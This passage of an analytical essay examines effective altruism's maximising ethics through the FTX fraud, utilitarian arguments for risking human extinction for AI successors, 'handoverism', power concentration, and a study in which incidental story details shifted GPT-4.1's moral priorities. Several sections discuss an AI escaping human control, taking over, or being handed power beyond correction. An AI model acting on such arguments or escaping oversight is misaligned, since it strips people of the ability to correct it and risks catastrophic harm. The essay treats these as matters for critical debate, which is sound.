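Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give his fortune to effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after billions of dollars in customer deposits had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

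Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, blames the movement itself. MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give" by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. Torres thinks this advice taught Bankman-Fried that integrity matters less than consequences. Torres is a long-standing, hostile critic of the movement, and taking a lawful job in finance is very different from stealing deposits.

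Trial testimony supports a narrower version of the charge. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing didn't work. If she was right, he knew the utilitarian argument for following such rules and rejected it.

Bankman-Fried also took expected value unusually literally. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described to him a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

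Defenders reply that Bankman-Fried betrayed the movement's principles. When FTX collapsed, MacAskill pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future* that warn against doing harm for the sake of good consequences. Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, so it is uncertain how far he was trying to maximise anything but his own position.

Bankman-Fried's conduct was bad for the goal in any case. The FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised, had promised grants for longtermist projects, but its staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of them. The case shows that the argument for following rules does little to restrain someone who feels clever enough to make exceptions, though one case can't show how often maximisers become fraudsters.

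### Whether utilitarians would risk human extinction

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs. If AI systems can get more pleasure than people from the same energy, the total view favours giving resources to the AIs. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe might not count the replacement of humans by AIs as one, because it concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include those AIs.

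A strict maximiser would sometimes take such a risk. Suppose that keeping humans in charge guarantees our survival but limits the future to 10% of the best feasible value. Suppose also that releasing AIs with utilitarian values has a 30% chance of producing the best feasible future, and otherwise leads to extinction and a future worth nothing. Releasing them then has three times the expected value of keeping humans in charge. Hendrycks imagines a similar choice after the public has voted to keep humans in control.

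His evidence that anyone would do this is much weaker. He lists marriages and a shared house that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, and concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He also cites one researcher's estimate, from Andrew Critch at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

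Utilitarians can reply that an AI able to escape human control would probably pursue some arbitrary goal unrelated to anyone's happiness, and that it might not be conscious. Either possibility lowers the 30% in the example, and if it falls below 10%, the maximiser keeps humans in charge. Many longtermists work on preventing an AI takeover for reasons like these.

Preserving humanity could also require only a tiny share of resources. Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks objects to this and compares it to keeping us in a terrarium, but with 20 billion galaxies within reach, our share would be two million galaxies. A maximiser should give up that share if doing so reduces the chance of losing everything by more than about one in 10,000. Hendrycks's best response is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely,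 and that a maximiser forced to choose between humans and AIs would choose the AIs.

The dispute has since widened to *handoverism*, the view that humanity should hand control to a very powerful AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an Axios report that many people at Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting this, and Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the denial and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

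People can support a handover for reasons other than utilitarianism. In Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, an employee of a large AI company says that rule by a benevolent AI is "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying. Someone who cared only about people alive today could hold the same view.

### Concentrated power and its justification

Critics also argue that longtermism makes concentrated power look legitimate. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) examines statements by AI industry leaders and concludes that they present private companies as the rightful stewards of humanity's future. If an investment might save civilisation, a venture capitalist can call an extreme gamble a moral duty and a regulator an obstacle. Promises about the distant future are also almost impossible to check, so they can attract money for a long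 time.

This shows how people can use longtermist language, though not how much difference it makes. Venture capitalists would look for large returns without such language. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats longtermism as a strand of free-market thinking that rejects democratic regulation, a description that fits some investors better than the philosophers. MacAskill and Assadi, for example, want to ensure that no single company or country controls advanced AI.

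Some cynics go further and say that companies warn about extinction to raise their share prices or to get governments to ban their smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

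That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but sincere people can concentrate power too. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen's complaint that training more people to make AI systems safe speeds up their adoption, which draws in more of these people and adds to "the collective concentration of power". The title of another article by Williams, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), sums up a related worry about the movement's independence.

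Longtermists can consistently oppose concentrated power if they think it makes the future worse. Someone who believes in democracy for its own sake can also object that eight billion people have a right to a say in their future, even if a few experts would choose better. A maximiser can't accept that reason, and can favour shared control only if they expect it to have better results.

### Giving the goal to an AI

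An AI system told to maximise total value could make all the mistakes described above on a larger scale. Its copies would share any error in their measure of value, so they would be a poor check on one another. It might also carry the error to the last row of the planner's table before anyone could stop it.

The case for handing control to an AI is that it might understand ethics better than we do. Hendrycks quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely to answer important moral questions correctly. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) quotes Alexander's view that all we should ask of a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence is "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." The argument depends on the system having both qualities, and people would have to be sure of its benevolence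 before giving up the power to correct it. Teslo objects that even a benevolent ruler would leave little room for self-determination. Hendrycks would rather give AI systems common-sense morality, and offers eigenism as a formal version of it.

An AI's moral priorities may also depend on incidental details of its training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories in which one character argues for either protecting future generations or helping people alive today. A Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, for example, links that character to an elite or a less prestigious university. The researchers then tested the model with 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 choices between fictional charities.

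| Training | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Linking concern for the future with elite universities doubled the share of future-focused answers. The researchers suggest the model represents its assistant character as similar to people from those universities.

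The charity results are harder to interpret. Training on stories with the universities assigned at random raised the model's probability of choosing the future-focused charity from 16% to 69%, but its open answers hardly changed, so it is unclear what its priorities were before or after the training. Favouring future generations in an answer is also a much weaker commitment than trying to maximise the value of all history. But if many officials and donors consulted the same assistant, a bias like this could push all their judgements in one direction, and a majority vote would no longer protect them from the unilateralist's curse.

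### Sharing the decisions

Who decides is becoming a more pressing question as AI companies make their employees and investors rich. nescio13 cites a November 2026 interview in which MacAskill expected Anthropic's IPO to free up a huge amount of money for charity over the following year.

In the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor suggest that wealthy donors consider delegating much of their giving. They also discuss paying for AI labour during a period of very rapid technological progress, when a busy donor might struggle to keep up.

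Donors who hand over their money can spread power or concentrate it, depending on who receives the money. If five donors who could each fund a dangerous project all defer to one adviser, the chance that a harmful project goes ahead falls from 58% to 16% on the earlier figures. But that adviser would control all the money, and one mistaken theory of value could determine how all of it is spent. A panel of five independent advisers voting by majority would reduce the chance of a harmful project to 3%.

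For most grants, a mistake only wastes money, and it is better to have many independent donors because a good but unusual project then needs to convince only one of them. This is a reason for *pluralism*, letting people with different values and methods each control some of the resources. Shared decisions matter more when one person's mistake would harm everyone and nobody could undo it, as with publishing instructions for a virus or releasing a powerful AI.

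*Reversibility* can make some decisions of the second kind more like the first. The expiry dates that MacAskill and Assadi propose for major treaties would let later generations correct a bad agreement, though they would also let a good one lapse. A maximiser who was certain of having the right values would see little benefit in letting others make corrections, and might resist a viatopia for the same reason. The safeguards therefore appeal most to maximisers who admit they may be wrong about what is valuable, while other people will want them most when a maximiser does not admit this.
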